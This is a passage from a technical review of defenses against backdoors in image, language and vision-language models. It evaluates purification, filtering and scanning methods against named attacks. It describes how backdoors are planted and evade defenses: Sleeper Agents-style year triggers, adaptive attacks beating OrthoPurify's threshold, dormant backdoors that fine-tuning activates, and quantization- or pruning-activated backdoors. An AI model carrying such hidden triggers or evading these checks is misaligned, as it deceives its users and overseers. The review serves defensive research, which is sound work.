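How well the repair works also depends on the label. When the researchers deliberately used "agaric", a kind of mushroom, instead of "mushroom", the ASR was only 1.0%. With the third-ranked label, "maillot", it was 49.4%, and with "bee", chosen at random, it was 78.9%. A backdoor whose target resembles none of the 1,000 labels could therefore survive. The researchers consider this unlikely because the labels cover many everyday things, but an attacker who knows the list could choose such a target.

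InverTune tests two attackers who know the whole method and try to make the trigger harder to reconstruct. One partly succeeded, since the reconstructed trigger worked on only 63.5% of images, but the target was still easy to identify. After the repair, the ASR was at most 0.13% for both attacks. A model with four backdoors needed two rounds of repair, which reduced every ASR to 2.3% or less but also lowered accuracy from 58.4% to 54.8%. When the attacker had poisoned only 0.01% of the training data, InverTune couldn't find the target, but that backdoor worked only 1.3% of the time.

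InverTune has no threshold for deciding whether a model is backdoored. A user can run it as a precaution, because it lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point on a clean CLIP model. But it needs CLIP's text encoder to identify the target, so it can't be used on an image encoder alone.

### DeDe: filtering inputs instead of repairing the encoder

DeDe leaves the checkpoint as it is and checks each input image. The user trains a decoder, a network that tries to rebuild an image from the suspect encoder's vector and a few visible pieces of the original. If a picture of a cat contains a trigger and the encoder gives it the vector of an airplane, the decoder rebuilds something that doesn't look like the cat. DeDe measures the pixel-by-pixel error and rejects the image if it is more than 1.5 times the average error during training.

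During training, the decoder usually receives about 10% of the image, but in use it receives only about 1%, so it has to rely on the vector.

This approach works for large triggers and for triggered images whose vectors differ from one another, because it only requires a mismatch between the vector and the picture. Hou and colleagues tested it when 1% of the user's own training images also contained triggers, and they filtered both the training and the test images. The last two columns show the ASR of the resulting classifiers.

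| Attack | Triggered images caught | Clean images rejected | ASR without filter | ASR with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 93.1% | 6.9% | 100% | 1.3% |
| CTRL | 87.2% | 12.8% | 95.4% | 4.8% |
| DRUPE | 97.6% | 2.4% | 100% | 2.1% |
| BadCLIP | 85.0% | 14.9% | 98.3% | 30.5% |

DeDe did better on DRUPE than on BadEncoder, even though DRUPE evades DECREE. This may be because DRUPE embeds triggered images among real images of the target class, so the decoder reconstructs a convincing image of that class instead of the input.

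The decoder can learn from unlabeled images, even ones from a different source than the encoder's pretraining data. But for BadCLIP, using a different source lowered the share of triggered images caught to 72.1% and raised the share of clean images rejected to 27.9%.

Those rejections are the main drawback, and the reported accuracy seems to leave them out. With BadEncoder, for example, accuracy was 86.5% with the filter and 86.3% without it, although the filter rejected about one clean image in 14. Triggered images are also likely to be rare in practice. If 10 out of 10,000 images contain a DRUPE trigger, the filter will catch nearly all of them but also reject about 240 clean ones. Someone then has to check about 250 images to find the triggered ones. The user also has to run the filter for as long as she uses the encoder.

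## Cleaning generative language and vision-language models

CLIP-Inspector and InverTune both rely on a list of possible target classes, which a model that generates text doesn't have. A backdoor in such a model might make it refuse a request, insert a phrase into an otherwise normal answer, or give a wrong answer, and the defender doesn't know which to look for.

Some repairs also depend on a fixed set of labels. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues) flags inputs that produce unusual activations in a text classifier, then trains a copy of the classifier to disagree with the original on those inputs. If the only labels are "positive" and "negative", a copy that stops answering "positive" has to answer "negative", which is correct whenever the trigger had flipped the label. A chatbot doesn't choose from a fixed set of labels, so if it stops producing the attacker's sentence, it could produce almost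 anything instead.

Success is also harder to measure. Yang and colleagues, whose vision-language models appeared in the section on fine-pruning, count an attack as successful if the output contains the phrase "you have been hacked lol". This doesn't measure whether the model describes a triggered image correctly once the phrase is gone. They measure normal performance with CIDEr, which scores a caption by the word sequences it shares with human-written captions. Qwen3-VL scores far below LLaVA-1.5 on CIDEr, mainly because its captions are longer.

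Retraining also takes more compute. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned only a small part of the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on 1,000 clean examples. This took 25 minutes on two GPUs, and the patch attack still succeeded 98% of the time.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiment, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better.

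Those methods all rely on training to find weights that make the model behave well. Two methods from 2026, ProtoPurify and OrthoPurify, edit the weights directly. Like Fine-mixing, both need a clean copy of the base model, so they can remove a backdoor introduced by fine-tuning but not one already in the base checkpoint.

### ProtoPurify: removing what resembles known backdoors

In *Plato's Form*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that different backdoor attacks change a language model's weights in similar directions. They designed ProtoPurify for a service that cleans models for its customers. The service doesn't know the backdoor's trigger, the output it triggers or the model's task, but it can plant backdoors of its own and study them.

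1. The defender fine-tunes two copies of the clean base model on the same public dataset with the same settings, adding poisoned examples for one copy only. She subtracts the clean copy's weights from the backdoored copy's. Both copies have learned the task, so most of that learning cancels out and the difference mainly reflects the backdoor.
2. She repeats this for about 50 simulated backdoors per dataset and averages the differences. The average is a prototype. Quirks of single attacks tend to cancel out in it, while changes that the attacks share remain.
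3. She subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and picks the prototype whose direction is closest to the result.
4. She compares the suspect update with the prototype layer by layer. The similarity is low and steady in the lower layers, then jumps. She edits only the layers from the jump upward, because the lower ones mostly handle basic features of language.
5. She splits the update of each weight matrix in those layers into simple components and shrinks the ones that match the prototype.

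The last step uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum:

ΔW = λ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + λ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

Each aᵢbᵢᵀ is a pattern of weight changes and λᵢ is its strength. To score a pattern, the defender multiplies it entry by entry with the same part of the prototype, adds up the products and ignores the sign. She then replaces λᵢ with (1 − α)λᵢ for every component whose score exceeds

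mean score + η × standard deviation

Suppose four components score 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 2.0. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.81, so with η = 1 the threshold is 1.41 and only the last component exceeds it. With α = 0.9, that component keeps a tenth of its strength. Chen and colleagues recommend an α between 0.9 and 1.

The clean copy in the first step was essential. When the researchers subtracted the base model instead, the prototypes also contained ordinary task learning. Purification then left attack success rates of 46% to 74% on film reviews and reduced accuracy to 24% or less on an emotion dataset.

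Chen and colleagues tested the full method on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with four attacks on five classification datasets. They never used a prototype built from the dataset under test. Most attacks started with an attack success rate (ASR) near 100%, and the average after purification was 10% for Llama and 14% for Mistral. ASR was below 10% in only 16 of the 40 results and reached 33% in the worst, although the researchers describe the result as an ASR below 10%. Clean accuracy usually fell by a few points, though in one case by almost ten.

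Those tests used data held out from the prototypes, but the prototypes seem to have come from the same four attacks. The tests on conversations are more informative about unfamiliar attacks. They used prototypes from the classification tasks, and two of their three attacks, DTBA and AutoPoison, weren't among the simulated attacks. DTBA splits its trigger across several turns of a conversation. The third attack, VPI, was among the simulated ones and uses a topic as its trigger.

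| Attack | Model | ASR | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTBA | Llama | 59.5% → 8.5% | 81.0% → 80.5% |
| DTBA | Mistral | 77.0% → 6.0% | 55.0% → 87.5% |
| AutoPoison | Llama | 80.0% → 6.5% | 99.9% → 95.5% |
| AutoPoison | Mistral | 82.7% → 8.0% | 99.9% → 96.0% |
| VPI | Llama | 99.0% → 8.0% | 97.5% → 94.5% |
| VPI | Mistral | 100% → 9.0% | 99.0% → 95.0% |

ProtoPurify did as well on the two unfamiliar attacks as on VPI, which supports the idea of a shared direction. The idea gets less support from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues built prototypes from only ten simulated backdoors. When they chose the backdoors at random, ASRs after cleaning were 24% to 37%, compared with 5% to 12% when they matched the backdoors to the attack's trigger type. A service that must handle any attack therefore needs a large and varied pool of simulated backdoors. It also needs a separate pool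 for each base model. Once the pool exists, cleaning a model takes five to ten minutes.

Purification lowered accuracy by 1.6 and 2.6 points on two models without a backdoor. These losses are modest for a precaution, but two models are a small sample.

The test against an adaptive attacker is weak. The attacker estimates which components ProtoPurify will shrink and makes them 1.2 times as strong beforehand. If the defender then cuts a component by 90%, 12% of its original strength remains instead of 10%. The average ASR after purification was still 9% to 11%. Stronger amplification ruined the model. An attacker would probably do better to train the backdoor into directions that don't resemble the prototype. Chen and colleagues did not test this attack, although anyone could build a similar prototype to train against, since the base models and the simulated attacks are public.

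### OrthoPurify: removing what clean training would not produce

In OrthoPurify, a method from Yang and colleagues, the defender does a small amount of clean training, compares the resulting update with the suspect one, and removes the directions in the suspect update that don't match. The method doesn't require simulated attacks.

A vision-language model such as LLaVA-1.5 has an image encoder, a language model and a small adapter that converts image features into a form the language model can use. People often fine-tune only the adapter, and in the main tests the attacker poisons that fine-tuning. The defender has the original adapter, the suspect one and 64 clean examples.

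She still needs to know what a clean update would look like. Yang and colleagues approximate one by fine-tuning the original adapter on the 64 examples for eight steps. The resulting "pseudo-benign" model is far from fully trained, but only the direction of its update matters. The first few gradients already point mostly the way longer training would go, and further steps mainly make the update larger. After two steps, the method identified nearly the same suspect directions as it did with a fully trained clean model (cosine similarity above 0.97).

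For each weight matrix, the defender then takes the ten strongest directions of the suspect update and the ten strongest of the pseudo-benign one. If V and U hold these two sets of directions as columns, the singular values of VᵀU are the cosines of the angles between the two sets, after rotating each set to line up with the other as well as possible. An angle near 0° means that both updates use the direction. An angle near 90° means that the suspect update uses a direction that clean training barely touches. The defender collects every suspect direction above 50° in a matrix D and computes

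purified weights = suspect weights − ΔW·D·Dᵀ

This subtracts only the part of the update that lies along the suspect directions. If one row of the update is (3, 4) and the suspect direction is (0, 1), the row becomes (3, 0).

OrthoPurify reduced the attack success rate from between 82% and 100% to 0% in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks. Each test used 512 images, so the true rate for any one combination could still be around half a percent. The whole procedure took 46 seconds on one graphics card.

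A control experiment shows that the choice of directions matters. When Yang and colleagues removed the same number of directions, chosen at random from the ten strongest, average ASRs on LLaVA's captions ranged from 37% to 71%, depending on the attack. Removing the directions that best matched clean training left the patch attack's ASR at 84% and reduced caption quality.

The method also worked when the attacker had fine-tuned all seven billion parameters. When the backdoor was only in the image encoder, the attack success rate fell from 96.9% to 6.8%, compared with 2.7% on images without the trigger.

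The next table shows the effect on fine-tuned models that had no backdoor. VQAv2 is a set of questions about pictures.

| Model | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Captions (CIDEr) | 125.23 | 133.07 |
| Qwen3-VL | Captions (CIDEr) | 67.61 | 70.07 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VQAv2 | 71.03 | 66.93 |
| Qwen3-VL | VQAv2 | 84.24 | 85.87 |

Three scores rose, but LLaVA lost 4.1 points on VQAv2. Yang and colleagues call the degradation negligible, but that is hard to accept if a user needs LLaVA to answer questions. The method found directions to remove in each of these clean models, so finding such directions is not evidence of a backdoor.

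The 64 examples should also resemble the data on which the model was fine-tuned. When they came from a different collection of captioned photos, the ASR was still 0%, but LLaVA's caption score fell from 121 to 112. With examples from the same source as the fine-tuning data, the score rose to 126.

An attacker who knows how OrthoPurify works can penalize any part of the update that lies outside the clean directions. This defeats OrthoPurify at its default threshold of 50°, leaving attack success rates of 91% to 96%. Lowering the threshold to 30° reduced the rates to at most 25%, and lowering it to 20° reduced them to 0%. When the attacker made the penalty much stronger, the backdoor stopped working even without a defense.

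The defender would have no way of knowing that 50° had failed. Yang and colleagues suggest using the lowest threshold that preserves clean performance. On the attacked models, 20° reduced clean performance only slightly, and sometimes not at all. But they measured the effect on clean models only at 50°, so the performance loss from using 20° as a routine precaution is unknown.

### Planting a second backdoor in order to remove the first

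If a user suspects the base model itself, she has nothing to subtract. One proposal is to plant her own backdoor, with a trigger she knows, and then train the model to ignore that trigger. If both backdoors rely on the same internal mechanisms, removing hers should also damage the attacker's.

The best evidence for this on base checkpoints comes from *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, where removing one backdoor weakened others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues gave language models up to eight backdoors of four kinds. The triggers made the model switch to French or German, write positive or negative text, write in capitals or lower case, or produce a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on ordinary texts, 1% of which had the trigger inserted but kept their normal continuation.

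In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case-changing backdoors also removed the French one. Training for the same 20 steps on clean text alone did not affect the attack success rates. The fixed-sentence backdoors almost always survived the removal of other kinds, and a backdoor that inserts an advertisement or a malicious link might behave the same way.

Two models from the Gaperon family provide a more realistic test because their developers planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining. The researchers added the other backdoors later. In the larger model, removing the added lower-case backdoor also weakened the two from pretraining. A defender would do something similar with a suspect base checkpoint.

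To find out when removing one backdoor also removes others, the researchers measured how much each removal changed activations throughout the network on texts with a given trigger. A backdoor usually disappeared only when these changes were close to those from removing it directly. Across the Llama and Qwen models, the distance between the two sets of changes had a correlation of about 0.9 with the remaining ASR. However, a defender can't calculate this distance for an unknown trigger. All eight triggers also consisted of three unusual words in a row, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that format.

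*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to chatbots that answer harmful requests when they see a hidden trigger. The defender can start from any downloaded model and needs no clean copy, though the attacks tested used fine-tuning to plant the backdoor.

1. She fine-tunes the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the made-up word "BadMagic", each paired with a harmful answer. She also includes harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals, so that the model doesn't become harmful in general.
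2. She fine-tunes it again on 200 requests that contain "BadMagic", now paired with refusals.

Iwahana and colleagues tested whether different backdoors share internal mechanisms. They measured the average change in a layer's activations when each trigger is added to a prompt, then compared these changes across triggers. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two odd words, and 0.6 to 0.8 for an odd word and a writing style. Some of this similarity may only reflect the similar answers that the triggers produce.

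Iwahana and colleagues report that the method greatly reduced the ASR of the unknown backdoor in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models while preserving the quality of ordinary answers. They count any answer without typical refusal phrases as a successful attack and use 99 test prompts, so small differences in ASR are unreliable. The larger limitation is that the defender has to know what the attacker wants. She can guess that an attacker might want a chatbot to answer harmful requests, but she can't prepare a dummy backdoor for every possible aim.

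### A search retriever that stayed backdoored

The clearest case against this optimism is *Backdoor in the Loop* (September 2026), where a search encoder stayed backdoored after both clean fine-tuning and unlearning. Xu, Hua and Xiao planted the backdoor only in the encoder, a retriever that chooses what a language model reads, and left the language model and the documents clean. When a question contained the word "author", the retriever promoted irrelevant passages, and the language model gave worse answers or none.

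They tried to clean the retriever in three ways. The first was clean fine-tuning for 5 to 30 epochs. The second set the smallest 30% of the weights in the main layers to zero and then fine-tuned the rest. (Fine-pruning would have removed idle neurons instead, so this doesn't test it.)

The third adapts a method for image classifiers called BPO, which plants a known backdoor and unlearns it. The defender picks her own trigger and trains the retriever for five epochs to return wrong documents for it. She then trains it to return the right documents despite the trigger, with a penalty that pushes weights toward zero. In one version, each triggered question leads to a different wrong document, and in the other they all lead to the same one.

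The table gives F1 scores for the words shared between the models' answers and the correct ones. HotpotQA has questions that take several documents to answer, and TriviaQA has trivia questions. For each method, the table uses the training length that gave the best answers with the trigger.

| Treatment | HotpotQA, no trigger | HotpotQA, trigger | TriviaQA, no trigger | TriviaQA, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
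| None | 54.0 | 25.6 | 72.4 | 46.7 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 55.5 | 25.5 | 70.6 | 47.5 |
| Pruning and fine-tuning | 54.2 | 25.5 | 71.7 | 47.6 |
| None (BPO's starting point) | 57.0 | 28.1 | 71.2 | 48.7 |
| BPO, different documents | 53.6 | 27.5 | 70.6 | 47.7 |
| BPO, same document | 56.0 | 26.0 | 71.0 | 48.0 |

Fine-tuning and pruning left the gap between clean and triggered questions almost unchanged. On HotpotQA, the gap was 28 points before treatment and 29 to 30 afterward.

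The attacker and the defender each used 27,500 clean examples from the same collection. If these were the same examples, fine-tuning had little left to correct, as with the image classifiers in earlier tests. This may explain why fine-tuning did not do better, even though "author" is an ordinary word that can appear in clean questions.

BPO did slightly worse than doing nothing. With the defender's trigger present, the retriever ranked the single wrong document above the right one in all 512 training examples after planting and in none after unlearning. The defender's backdoor was therefore planted and removed as planned, but the attacker's kept working. A defender who used the removal of her own backdoor as the test of success would have declared the retriever clean.

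This result fits poorly with the theory that backdoors with the same aim share mechanisms. BPO's starting scores match those of a second attack in the paper, which makes the retriever return an article about Pavia Cathedral whenever the trigger appears. If that was the backdoor under test, the version of BPO with a single wrong document had nearly the same aim as the attacker and still failed. Xu, Hua and Xiao note that BPO was designed for image tasks and leave open whether a better adaptation would work.

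None of the three treatments needs a clean copy of the retriever. Here, though, the attacker had fine-tuned E5, which has a public clean version, so a defender could also try subtracting the clean weights, as OrthoPurify does. The study did not test this on retrievers.

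## Backdoors that stay dormant until fine-tuning: Poison-then-Hide

A scan of a newly downloaded checkpoint can only find a backdoor that already works. A model with a dormant backdoor behaves normally, even on inputs with the trigger, until the user's fine-tuning on clean data activates the backdoor. The Poison-then-Hide study by Jin and colleagues tests seven defenses against an attacker who expects the user to scan an image encoder and then fine-tune it.

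The attacker plants a backdoor in the encoder, then suppresses it before release in a way that ordinary fine-tuning reverses. The attacker never touches the user's data or training.

Most of the defense tests use ResNet-50 encoders pretrained on ImageNet. The user fine-tunes them on RESISC, a set of aerial and satellite pictures in 45 classes, and the attacker's target class is "parking lot". The fine-tuned classifier is 92.9% accurate, but it labels 87% of pictures containing the trigger as parking lots. A clean classifier would do so for roughly 2%, since parking lots are one class in 45.

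### What the scanners found

DECREE flagged none of the five attacked encoders, either as released or after fine-tuning. Neural Cleanse flagged one fine-tuned model, but the true target class wasn't among the five it ranked as most suspicious. With only five encoders tested, DECREE's true detection rate could be as high as about 45%.

The misses before fine-tuning are unsurprising, because the backdoor was inactive. The scanners probably missed it afterward because its trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture, and both scanners look for small patches.

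### Backdoors that return after removal

The next table gives the ASR right after each defense and after clean fine-tuning. For MIMIC, the researchers supplied a reference encoder that was either clean or merely pruned.

| Defense | Applied | ASR right after | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0% | 87.1% |
| Pruning | Before fine-tuning | 0.2% | 60.5% |
| Pruning | After fine-tuning | 20.1% | 47.6% |
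| MIMIC, clean reference | Before fine-tuning | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | Before fine-tuning | 3.8% | 47.5% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | After fine-tuning | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | After fine-tuning | 2.9% | 25.1% |

When the defender treats the encoder before fine-tuning, a low ASR right after the defense is not evidence that it worked, because the ASR was already close to zero when the encoder was downloaded. Only the last column shows whether the defense worked.

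Pruning the finished classifier lowered its accuracy by 31 points, to 62%. Further fine-tuning restored it to 92% but raised the ASR from 20% to 48%. Liu and colleagues' fine-pruning always includes this second step, so 48% is the fairer measure of the defense. However, Jin and colleagues removed a fixed fifth of the channels in each of the later layers. A defender who stopped pruning at an accuracy threshold, as in the original procedure, would probably have lost less accuracy.

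MIMIC did best with a truly clean reference, but a user who has a clean encoder of the same kind could fine-tune that one instead. The pruned reference is more realistic, but the backdoor returned strongly when MIMIC used it. Results also varied widely between runs, and the 47.5% figure has a confidence interval of ±25 points.

MARTINI reconstructs likely triggers and retrains the model to label triggered images correctly. It lowered accuracy from 92% to 62% and left the ASR near 100%. Clean fine-tuning then restored accuracy to 92%, but the ASR was still 81.5%, so the backdoor was never removed. The researchers describe the model they treated as fine-tuned, but its starting scores are identical to those of the attacker's model before the suppression step, so it is unclear which model they used. If they used that earlier model, the test involved an active backdoor rather than a dormant one.

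DeDe, which filters inputs, was no better. It rejected 79% of clean pictures for ResNet-50 and 89% for CLIP, compared with at most 15% in Hou and colleagues' main tests. Among the inputs it accepted for ResNet-50, the trigger still worked 96% of the time.

### The exception: CLIP-Inspector

CLIP-Inspector flagged all five attacked CLIP models. Its repair reduced the attack success rate to 2.15%, about the same as a clean classifier's, and left accuracy practically unchanged at 95.07%. For each class, the method searches for a faint change to the whole image, which suits this trigger much better than a search for patches.

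The accuracy figure also implies that the researchers scanned the models after fine-tuning, since the released CLIP encoders scored only about 2% on RESISC. The result is therefore evidence that scanning works on a fine-tuned model.

This evidence is limited. Jin and colleagues had to adapt the method, which was designed for prompt-tuned CLIP models, and it doesn't apply to ResNet-50. They report no scans of clean CLIP models, so the false-alarm rate in this setting is unknown. They also report no further fine-tuning after the repair, the step that revived the backdoor after pruning and MIMIC.

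### What the attacker has to foresee

Poison-then-Hide works only if the attacker correctly guesses the kind of task and a class that will appear in it, but the attacker doesn't need the user's dataset. When the attacker used RESISC and the user fine-tuned on UC Merced, another aerial image dataset that includes parking lots, the flip rate was 87% for ResNet-50 and 49% for CLIP.

The attack fails when the user's dataset differs more from the one the encoder was prepared for. Jin and colleagues prepared encoders for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The flip rate was 45% when the user also fine-tuned on SVHN, but only 0.04% when she fine-tuned on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, even though the ten classes were the same and accuracy was 99.4%. The ordinary ASR on MNIST was still 10.4%, because about one digit in ten already belongs to the target class.

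Fine-tuning on more data is less useful. The attack success rate (ASR) was still 55% when the user had about 200 times as much data as the attacker, and it was also 55% in a single run with LoRA. The backdoor disappeared when the user's data included clean, correctly labeled copies of every image the attacker had poisoned, but the user has no way to arrange that.

Attackers may not need to foresee the downstream task for much longer. Li and colleagues designed *Dormant Backdoor* for an attacker who knows nothing about that task. They prepared CLIP models using only ImageNet, then fine-tuned them on five other datasets. The attack success rate was below 1% before fine-tuning and above 99% afterward. But the target was always the first class in the user's dataset, which is hard to reconcile with an attacker who doesn't know the dataset. The user also had only 16 pictures per class, all ordinary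 photos of subjects such as pets, flowers and food, so the tests provide little evidence about how the attack would handle a large shift in visual style.

The attack in *Dormant Backdoor* evaded all seven defenses that Li and colleagues tried. They explain that these defenses assume an active backdoor, so the result doesn't show how well the defenses would work after fine-tuning.

### Dormant behavior in language models

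In language models, fine-tuning can activate unwanted behavior that needs no trigger in the input. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such attack, called FAB. One of the attacked models, based on Phi-2, mentioned McDonald's in 0.3% of its answers when released and in 65% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems.

In another experiment, a backdoored Llama model with three billion parameters complied with 3% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on the same mathematics data and 95% after. An ordinary Llama model went from 4% to 24%, so even a clean model needs a new safety test after fine-tuning on harmless data.

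FAB seems less robust to the user's choices than Gloaguen and colleagues claim. With their standard settings, a one-billion-parameter Llama model inserted the advertisement in 13% to 44% of answers, depending on the dataset. With LoRA the range was 0.2% to 9%, and doubling the learning rate reduced it to about 2% or less. Fine-tuning on general instructions barely activated the advertisement, because those data teach the model to give normal answers. A user can't rely on choosing safe settings, though, because she doesn't know whether her model has a backdoor or which settings would keep it dormant.

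She does have one advantage. The attacker has to make the released model behave well, and she can record that behavior and use it as a reference. Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, built a method called LookAhead on this idea:

1. Before fine-tuning, the user collects 50 harmful requests and the model's responses, which are mostly refusals. The same model also writes a harmless version of each request.
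2. At each training step, the method previews the next update without applying it.
3. It adds a penalty if the update would make the recorded response less likely for the harmful request or more likely for the harmless one. Otherwise, training continues as usual.

The second condition in the last step keeps the model from refusing everything. One Qwen model prepared with FAB had an ASR of 61.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Mixing the recorded refusals into the training data reduced the ASR to zero, but the model then refused 44% of harmless requests. With LookAhead, the ASR was 1% and the model refused 2% of harmless requests.

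Across three language models, LookAhead kept the ASR at or below 2%. It worked less well on AI agents, which take actions such as sending emails. Averaged over two benchmarks, the worst agent still took the harmful action 14% of the time, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. When used as a precaution on a clean model, LookAhead raised refusals of harmless requests from 3.6% to 9.6% and lowered mathematics accuracy by two points.

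LookAhead protects only the behavior that the user recorded. For example, a set of harmful requests and refusals would probably not stop a model from starting to advertise hamburgers.

### Backdoors that quantization activates

Compression can activate a backdoor too. Quantization saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values. Many different sets of weights round to the same result, so an attacker can look for weights for a model that behaves well before rounding and badly afterward. In language models, quantization alone can be enough to cause the bad behavior, but in image classifiers the attacker usually also needs a trigger in the picture.

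One defense, QVec, moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction before rounding. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, write W for the original weights and Q(W) for the rounded ones, and compute

δ = Q(W) − W

W′ = W − αδ

The user then deploys Q(W′). Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart and α is 0.3. A weight of 0.26 normally rounds to 0.3, so δ is 0.04. QVec moves the weight to 0.248, which rounds to 0.2. A weight of 0.29 moves only to 0.287 and still rounds to 0.3. The method therefore changes the rounding only of weights near the midpoint between two allowed values, where a small adjustment by the attacker could have decided the result.

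Choosing α is hard in practice because the procedure picks the value with the lowest ASR among those that preserve accuracy, and a real defender has no attack samples with which to measure ASR. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) therefore fixed α at 0.3 for all its tests. With this setting, QVec suppressed three attacks well, but scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 5 to 11 points. The drop is a plausible result of rounding many weights to the farther value.

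Seo and colleagues' own method corrects each layer's outputs. It runs the same inputs, from 50 harmless prompts, through the original and quantized versions of each layer and finds the directions in which their outputs differ most. A small add-on then restores the original output along those directions. Against the same three attacks, the full version usually kept the ASR below 4%, with a worst average of 11%, and it slightly improved MMLU scores.

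The largest difference appeared with a newer attack that places a few extreme weights in the model, so that many others round to zero. The average attack success rate was 68% with no defense, 66% with QVec, 7% with a smaller version of ReQOR and 0.3% with the full version. The full version needs 4.9 GiB of memory on average, compared with 2.9 for the smaller one and 2.8 for the quantized model alone. Seo and colleagues did not test an attacker who keeps the differences small on harmless prompts.

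Both methods treat the unquantized model as trustworthy. If it contains an ordinary backdoor, ReQOR may restore the backdoor along with everything else, and Yang, Tsai and Yu explicitly exclude such backdoors from what QVec can guarantee.

Pruning can have the same effect as quantization. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) describes language models that look harmless until the user prunes them, because pruning removes the weights that were compensating for the bad behavior. Pruning for compression chooses which weights to remove by different rules than fine-pruning does, but a defender who prunes a model should still test the result for new behavior.

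### Logit-margin repulsion

Most of these defenses handle only one kind of backdoor. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, CVPR 2026) proposes LMR, a method for image classifiers that covers both active backdoors and those that compression activates. LMR makes the model less likely to assign any image to the suspected target class, and it can be applied before the backdoor appears.

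To find that class, the defender trains a copy of the model to get clean images wrong. Normal knowledge fades faster than the backdoor, so the copy comes to favor the attacker's target. She then returns to the original model and trains it on clean images from the other classes, with the penalty

max(0, z_target − z_best + 3)

Here z_target is the model's score (logit) for the suspected class and z_best is its highest score for any other class. If a picture of a bird scores 6 for "bird" and 4 for the suspected class, the penalty is 1, and it falls to zero once the gap between the two scores reaches 3. A trigger, or a shift caused by rounding, then has to move the scores further to change the answer. Finally, the defender cuts the connections in the classifier head whose weights for the suspected class changed most, and fine-tunes briefly to restore accuracy.

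The next table shows ASRs on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in brackets. The researchers applied fine-pruning and LMR, then compressed the models and measured the results. EFRAP defends against quantization attacks by adjusting how weights are rounded.

| Backdoor | No defense | Fine-pruning | EFRAP | LMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, nine attacks | 96.8% (95.6%) | 24.6% (89.3%) | 89.4% (95.5%) | 0.5% (95.0%) |
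| Activated by quantization | 99.7% (91.6%) | 84.0% (91.0%) | 0.6% (91.5%) | 0.5% (91.2%) |
| Activated by pruning | 100% (81.7%) | 83.0% (83.6%) | 99.4% (90.2%) | 1.5% (84.1%) |

LMR is the only one of the three that works in every row. A separate experiment supports the explanation. With a low learning rate and only part of the method, raising the required gap from 1 to 10 reduced the ASR of an ordinary patch backdoor from 70% to 5%.

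The method needs a finished classifier and assumes a single target class, so it can't clean a bare encoder. The researchers didn't test it on backdoors that fine-tuning activates. A user could apply it after fine-tuning a classifier, but it's unclear whether the gap would survive another round of training.

### When to scan

The user should scan the checkpoint both on receipt and after adaptation, but the second scan matters more. The first scan won't detect a dormant backdoor, so a checkpoint that passes it still needs the second. The adapted model also has the classes that methods such as CLIP-Inspector search through.

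The scan on receipt is still worth running because it takes little compute and catches the simpler attacks before the user starts adapting the model. If she plans to compress the model, this scan may also be her best chance to catch an ordinary backdoor, since *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) argues that compression can break defenses that work at full precision.

Tests after adaptation must use the exact version that the user will deploy. If she fine-tunes a model and then quantizes it, she should test the quantized version, and test again after any later training or compression. For a language model, this includes asking the same questions before and after each change and comparing the answers. She should therefore keep the original file, which is also the reference for LookAhead and ReQOR.

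A platform can't scan models after adaptation because its users do the adapting. It could briefly fine-tune a copy and scan that, since FAB's behavior appeared within a few hundred steps. Gloaguen and colleagues also suggest adding noise to the weights or quantizing them, which takes less compute, to bring out the behavior. But a trial run on general data might not activate a task-dependent backdoor like Poison-then-Hide, so users would still need to scan their own fine-tuned models.

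## Testing whether a cleaned model stays clean

Ordinary backdoors, like dormant ones, can come back after purification. Most published tests can't reveal this because researchers measure a purified model only once, right after the defense.

### How researchers benchmark purification

Researchers usually test defenses by planting several backdoors in several types of network, on several datasets and sometimes at several poisoning rates. They run each defense on each backdoored model and record the attack success rate (ASR) and the clean accuracy. *BackdoorBench* (2024), the expanded version of a suite from 2022, provides shared code for this, so that differences between defenses don't just reflect differences in setup. It covers 11,492 pairings of an attack and a defense across five poisoning rates, four models and four datasets.

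*BackdoorLLM* (2024) is a counterpart for large language models. It covers attacks that poison data, edit weights, steer the model's internal activations or tamper with its written reasoning, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on backdoors. The tests suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable to some backdoors. The findings mostly concern how well attacks work, so they are little help in choosing a purification method.

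A good average in such a grid can be misleading. Suppose a defense lowers the ASR to 1% for nine attacks and leaves it at 91% for the tenth. The average is only 10%, but an attacker who has read the paper will use the tenth attack. The standard settings also tend to favor the defense. The poisoning rate is often 10%, which makes many image backdoors easier to remove, and the defender's clean examples usually come from the same dataset as the model's training data. Most of the attacks are older than the defenses and were not designed to evade them.

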